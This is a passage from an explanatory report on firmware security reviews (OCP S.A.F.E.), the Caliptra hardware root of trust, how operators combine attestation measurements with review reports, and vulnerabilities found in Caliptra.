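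Voluntary publication is probably still better than the private audits it replaced. If vendors had to publish every result, some might avoid reviews. A public list of reviews that have begun, like the registers of clinical trials, would be a reasonable compromise because it would reveal missing reports without describing any flaws. Buyers can also ask for products that meet S.O.L.I.D., which already requires publication.

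### Reviewing only the changes

A full review of every firmware update would be slow and expensive, so reviewers examine the differences from the version they already assessed. The vendor supplies the changes to the architecture, documents and source code. The reviewers check whether new features create threats that the threat model doesn't cover, read the changed code and look for side effects on the rest of the code. IOActive also does this for new products built on a platform it has already reviewed.

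IOActive expects such reviews to need 75–90% less code-review effort than the first one. If the first took 40 days of code reading, the next would take 4 to 10 days. This is a forecast from a company that sells the service, and it excludes other work such as retesting. The forecast seems plausible for a small update but much less so for a release that rewrites the start-up code.

Reviewing only the changes to firmware relies on the first review. If the reviewers missed a flaw then, they will probably miss it again, because nobody is asked to reread unchanged code. Someone reviewing only the changes to EDK II would have had a chance to catch the network-boot flaw when the faulty length calculation first appeared. They would have had a second chance in November 2010, when The Hacker News reports that the calculation was added to the code for IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. In later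 years, the reviewer would have had little reason to look at it. Reviewers could reduce this risk by running AI tools over the whole code at each release, which would take far less of their time than rereading it.

### From source code to binary

Reviewers read source code, but a device runs a binary, the file that a compiler produces from the source. The hash in the report identifies the binary. If the vendor compiles a different version of the source, or an attacker tampers with the build system, the hash could identify a binary containing code that the reviewers never saw. Attackers tampered with the build system of the software company SolarWinds in 2020. They inserted malicious code during compilation, so the company's source files looked clean.

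A report can contain a repository tag, which identifies the source, and a hash, which identifies the binary. Listing them together doesn't prove that the binary was built from that source. The framework doesn't call for reviewers to compile the firmware themselves and compare the result with the vendor's binary. IOActive checks the security of the vendor's build system, and Atredis Partners includes build standards among the documents it examines. These checks make a mismatch less likely, but the buyer still has to trust the vendor's build process.

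Reproducible builds would provide better evidence, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. The reviewers could compile the code they had read and put the resulting file's hash in the report. If the source is public, buyers can also compile it and compute the hash. Microsoft has published the Azure Integrated HSM firmware, which makes this check possible in principle if outsiders can reproduce the exact file that Microsoft installs on its servers.

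## How reviews work together with the Caliptra root of trust

To use the hash in a S.A.F.E. report, an operator needs to know which firmware a device is actually running. Caliptra provides that information from inside the chip. It is a block of circuitry, with its own small processor and firmware, that designers build into larger chips such as CPUs, GPUs and storage controllers. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, and Bryan Kelly announced it in October 2022 with the other founding companies. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, hosts the circuit design and code, which anyone may read and use.

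### What Caliptra does inside a chip

Caliptra gives the chip an identity, stores measurements of its firmware and signs those measurements on request.

The identity is based on a secret that never leaves the chip. When the chip starts, Caliptra combines this secret with the hash of its own firmware and derives a signing key from the result. If someone changes that firmware, the chip derives a different key, so the altered firmware can't sign with the old one. A chain of certificates connects the key to the chip's manufacturer, which lets an operator tell a genuine chip from an imitation.

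Caliptra relies on the chip's own start-up code to compute hashes of the rest of the firmware and send them to it, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a set of conference slides. In *Caliptra Security Assessment*, NCC Group's review of an early version, Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023) identified as a weakness that the start-up code also loaded Caliptra's firmware, while Caliptra could not measure that code. An operator therefore had to trust the chipmaker's start-up code as well as Caliptra.

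Version 2.0, from April 2025, partly fixes this. It adds a companion controller for chip-specific firmware, which Caliptra itself loads, and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. Version 2.1, from October 2025, adds quantum-resistant key exchange and a system for managing the encryption keys in storage drives. Bryankel (2025), in *Caliptra 2.1*, puts the whole subsystem at about 1.64 million logic gates, roughly 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. That is tiny compared with a modern GPU, which has tens of billions of transistors.

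### From a measurement to a report

Caliptra identifies the firmware on a device, and a S.A.F.E. report lists the flaws still open in one firmware version. Because the same hash appears in both, an operator can combine them. *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains*, Microsoft's 2024 post, sets out the check:

1. The operator asks the device for its measurements, usually through SPDM, a standard protocol for such queries. The request should include a fresh random number, so that an attacker can't replay an old answer.
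2. The operator compares the measurements with the vendor's reference manifest, the signed list of hashes of genuine firmware. A match shows that the vendor released this firmware for this device and considers the listed versions compatible with one another.
3. The operator looks for a short-form report with the same hash.
4. The operator verifies the report's signature with the review provider's public key. It would be sensible to check at this point that the provider still has its approval.
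5. A program applies the operator's own policy to the open findings in the report.

The third step is difficult because a vendor may distribute firmware as a file with a header and padding, while the device measures only the part that it loads into memory. The two hashes then differ even though the code is the same. Keysight explains that S.A.F.E. is moving from hashes of stored files to runtime measurements, so that the values still match when a vendor repackages the firmware.

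Another difficulty is that a server's remote management controller typically runs one large signed firmware image containing many software packages. If the vendor changes even one package, the image's hash changes and no longer matches the one in the review report. In a talk listed by CHIPS Alliance (2026) for that October's Open Compute Project summit, Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa of KonaSense proposed recording each package separately in a public log and having the machine measure each one at start-up. An operator could then see which packages had changed since the review.

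### An invented example

Suppose an operator buys an AI server and adopts the sample policy from Microsoft's post, which requires every device to run reviewed firmware with no open finding of medium severity or higher (a CVSS score of at least 4.0). The devices, hashes and scores in this example are invented.

| Device | Measured hash | In vendor's manifest? | Matching report? | Worst open finding | Result |
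|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 7c1e… | Yes | Yes | 2.4 (low) | Pass |
| Network card | b09a… | Yes | Yes | 6.1 (medium) | Fail |
| Storage drive | 42fd… | Yes | No | Unknown | Fail |

All three devices run genuine firmware, so an operator who checked only the manifest would accept the whole server. The operator can use the reports to distinguish between the devices. The GPU has one minor flaw that the policy tolerates. The network card has a flaw that its vendor has published but not repaired, and the operator can read the description before deciding what to do. For example, if an attacker needs access to a management port to exploit the flaw, the operator might block that port and grant an exception.

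The storage drive is harder to handle because its vendor released an update last week and the only published report covers the previous version. The operator may not be able to go back to that version if the drive rejects older firmware. The operator can leave the server idle until a reviewer has examined the changes, or set a grace period during which new firmware can run without a report. Most operators would probably choose the grace period, since an idle AI server is expensive and a security update is usually safer than the version it replaces.

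The simple rule isn't enough, because the policy program can't apply a CVSS threshold to a hardware finding scored on the JIL scale, and it will pass a device whose report omits an embargoed flaw. The program should also check later security notices.

### The report as a second signature

A device normally decides whether to run firmware by checking the vendor's signature. An attacker who steals the vendor's signing key can sign malicious firmware that the device will accept. With the right keys, the attacker can also sign a false reference manifest, so the malicious firmware passes the second step of the check too.

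The attacker still can't produce a genuine S.A.F.E. report, because the malicious firmware has a new hash and no review provider has signed a report containing it. Microsoft's post therefore describes the report as a secondary signature on the firmware. To defeat the check, the attacker would also have to steal the key of a review provider, which is a separate company with its own defenses.

This protection works only when an operator refuses firmware that has no report. The device checks only the vendor's signature, so it will still start the malicious firmware. The operator can then keep the machine away from customers' data, but the attacker's code is already running on it. A grace period like the one in the example gives the attacker that much time.

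A second signature also doesn't help if an attacker tampered with the vendor's build system before the review, because the report may then contain the malicious binary's hash. And it doesn't stop an attacker from installing an old, reviewed version with a flaw that became public later, because the report for that version still has a valid signature.

### Intel's demonstration and Microsoft's ledgers

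Intel demonstrated the idea publicly when S.A.F.E. launched. According to Bryankel, the live demonstration at the October 2023 summit was to cover end-to-end attestation of a platform's firmware, with short-form reports providing assurance about each measured item. Mohan Kumar, an Intel Fellow, described the aim in the Open Compute Project announcement as "assurances of security through verifiable attestation". Neither account names the devices or describes what happened when a device failed the check. The demonstration came before Caliptra 1.0, and Intel was not one of Caliptra's founders, which suggests the method can work with any root of trust that signs its measurements.

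Microsoft has gone further with the records behind the check by helping start SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), an IETF effort to define public ledgers for statements about products. Anyone who vouches for firmware enters a signed statement that nobody can later alter or delete. If a vendor replaced an unfavorable S.A.F.E. report with a better one, the original entry would remain. The ledger can show who made a statement and that it hasn't changed, but not whether it is true.

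Microsoft runs its own version, Code Transparency Services, and described it in August 2025 as a central part of Azure's confidential computing services. The ledger runs inside isolated, attested hardware, which should prevent Microsoft's staff from editing it unnoticed. The arrangement is slightly circular, because the ledger that helps customers trust the hardware depends on similar hardware.

Azure also keeps a ledger of device identities. At each stage of manufacturing, its key-management system collects the public part of the identity that Caliptra created inside the chip. It checks this against the list of parts and the manufacturing records before endorsing the device for use in Azure. Azure can later renew or revoke that endorsement. These checks can help detect counterfeit or substituted chips, which a firmware review could not do.

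### Does anyone enforce such a policy?

No operator appears to have said publicly that it automatically blocks devices based on S.A.F.E. reports. Microsoft's 2024 post explains how an organization could do this when it installs, starts or runs a device, but doesn't describe Azure doing so.

The attestation half of the check is already in use. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes how Google's job scheduler can query a machine's roots of trust and compare the measurements with a policy written for that machine, so that user data and jobs go only to machines running the software Google intended. Google's staff might consider S.A.F.E. reports when deciding what to allow, but they would do that in advance. Azure also admits only systems with an approved security configuration, and in Microsoft's account, approval doesn't depend on a S.A.F.E. report.

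Microsoft's audit rule for boot code comes closest to enforcement, but it applies when a company submits code for signing, and nobody has to look up a report when a machine starts. Strictly requiring reports for running machines would also be impractical today, because so few have been published that most of the equipment in any data center would fail.

### Reviewing the root of trust

The check relies on the device reporting its measurements accurately. If a flaw in Caliptra lets an attacker run one piece of firmware while the device reports the hash of another, the operator will find a genuine review report for firmware that isn't running. The root of trust therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the firmware it measures.

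NCC Group reviewed version 0.9 of Caliptra for Microsoft in August and September 2023, under the S.A.F.E. program. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM and firmware. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) reports 26 vulnerabilities, all addressed before publication. The full report lists two high-severity issues, five medium, six low and thirteen informational, and Kisliakov and colleagues explain that the informational issues were not current vulnerabilities. The Caliptra team fixed 25 of the 26 issues and accepted the risk of the other, which was informational.

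One high-severity flaw was in the permanent start-up code. Caliptra shared a hash-calculating circuit with the rest of the chip, and the lock meant to prevent simultaneous use had a gap. A malicious component elsewhere in the chip could interfere at the right moment and make Caliptra verify a clean firmware image but run a malicious one. The other high-severity flaw was in the code that gives different parts of the chip their own keys. Adding a new branch to the tree of keys could change the key used by an existing branch, and the device might then sign an attestation with a key that didn't match its certificate.

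The reviewers approved of the decision to write the firmware in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. They found only one such error, with low impact. But Rust lets programmers suspend some of its protections in sections marked "unsafe", and Caliptra had hundreds of these. The reviewers didn't have time to examine them all, so they concentrated on the ones an attacker could reach from outside. They were skeptical of Caliptra's defenses against fault injection, which relied on extra checks and random delays in the software. They compared adding such defenses throughout a large program to "playing whack-a-mole" and recommended sensors in the hardware.

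NCC Group's 2023 review was productive, and it is more useful because the reviewers were open about what they couldn't cover. They examined code from before version 1.0, so their findings don't apply to the second controller, new cryptography and new ways to load firmware added in versions 2.0 and 2.1.

There is less evidence for later reviews. The CHIPS Alliance slides from 2025 describe Caliptra's circuit design, ROM and firmware as S.A.F.E. audited, and Kelly's post on version 2.1 mentions independent S.A.F.E. reviews and mathematical verification by outside firms. Neither source names a reviewer or gives results for version 2.x. The slides describe the review of the companion controller's software as still to come.

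Researchers have since found flaws in the new versions. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) describes one from June 2026 with a CVSS score of 7.2. Caliptra's firmware mishandled the result of a check, so an attacker could bypass verification of the companion controller's firmware during an update performed without a restart. A security team at NVIDIA found the flaw, and versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 fixed it.

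A flaw published in August matters more for attestation, although its severity score was only 5.6. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an attacker who already controlled the companion controller could change firmware after Caliptra had verified it but before Caliptra loaded it. Caliptra would still report the hash of the original firmware, so every step of the operator's check would succeed even though the device was running different firmware.

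This flaw is the same general kind of error as the one NCC Group found in 2023, but in later code. The attack is difficult and depends on how the chipmaker arranged the chip's memory, which explains the moderate score. Lutra Security lists version 2.1.2 as unaffected, but the flaw is in ROM, so a manufacturer can't correct it in chips already made. Those chips have to rely on other protections.

The open design probably helped here. Outsiders can read the code, and the project itself publishes its flaws, including a less serious one described in OSV's *Production Debug-Unlock Token Verification Missing Device Binding* (2026). A proprietary root of trust may have no published flaws only because fewer people have examined it.

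### Audits of the finished chip

As with PUFrt, a review of the public Caliptra code doesn't cover the chip around it. Each chipmaker supplies the memory, the fuses that hold secrets and the source of random numbers, and connects them to Caliptra.

According to Keysight's *Caliptra™️ Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a manufacturer must complete a separate trademark audit before it can claim that a product uses Caliptra, and many combine this audit with a S.A.F.E. review. IOActive advertises in *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments from a Founding Review Provider* that it is also approved to perform the trademark audits. The open-source license lets anyone build the design into a chip without an audit, so a buyer should look for the trademark and not just a statement that the chip contains Caliptra code.

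A committee of Caliptra's four founding companies controls the trademark. AMD and NVIDIA sell data-center chips, and Google and Microsoft design their own, so the committee sets rules for its members' products and their competitors'. Outside auditors reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it.

### What the combination shows about an AI chip

Caliptra is intended for chips such as GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI processors). If such a chip has Caliptra and a published report for its current firmware, an operator can confirm that the chip is genuine, that it loaded a particular firmware version, and that an approved firm examined that version. The operator can also read the published open findings. A company that rents the chip to run a confidential AI model could make the same check if the cloud provider passes on the attestation.

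Kelly wrote in 2023 that S.A.F.E. combined with attestation "removes trust in a single entity". The claim is fair if it means the customer no longer depends on the cloud company's word alone. But the customer still has to trust the chipmaker's circuitry and build process, and a reviewer whom the vendor pays.

The reviewers may also have missed a flaw, and the measurements can't reveal one. Measurements usually record what the chip loaded at start-up, so they won't change if an attacker later exploits a flaw to take control of the running firmware. A review also covers only its agreed scope. A Scope 1 report on a GPU's firmware, for example, is no evidence that the chip resists physical attack, and it doesn't cover the circuits that do the AI calculations. A component that the chip doesn't measure won't appear in the attestation.

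Neither the report nor the firmware measurements contain information about the AI model. A GPU produces the same firmware hashes whether it is training a language model or forecasting the weather. To identify the model, an operator would also need measurements of the software and files loaded above the firmware, for example from a trusted execution environment. A panel at the October 2026 summit was due to discuss this kind of end-to-end attestation for AI workloads. With those measurements, a matching hash would show which model file the machine had loaded, but someone would still have to test the model to learn how it behaves.
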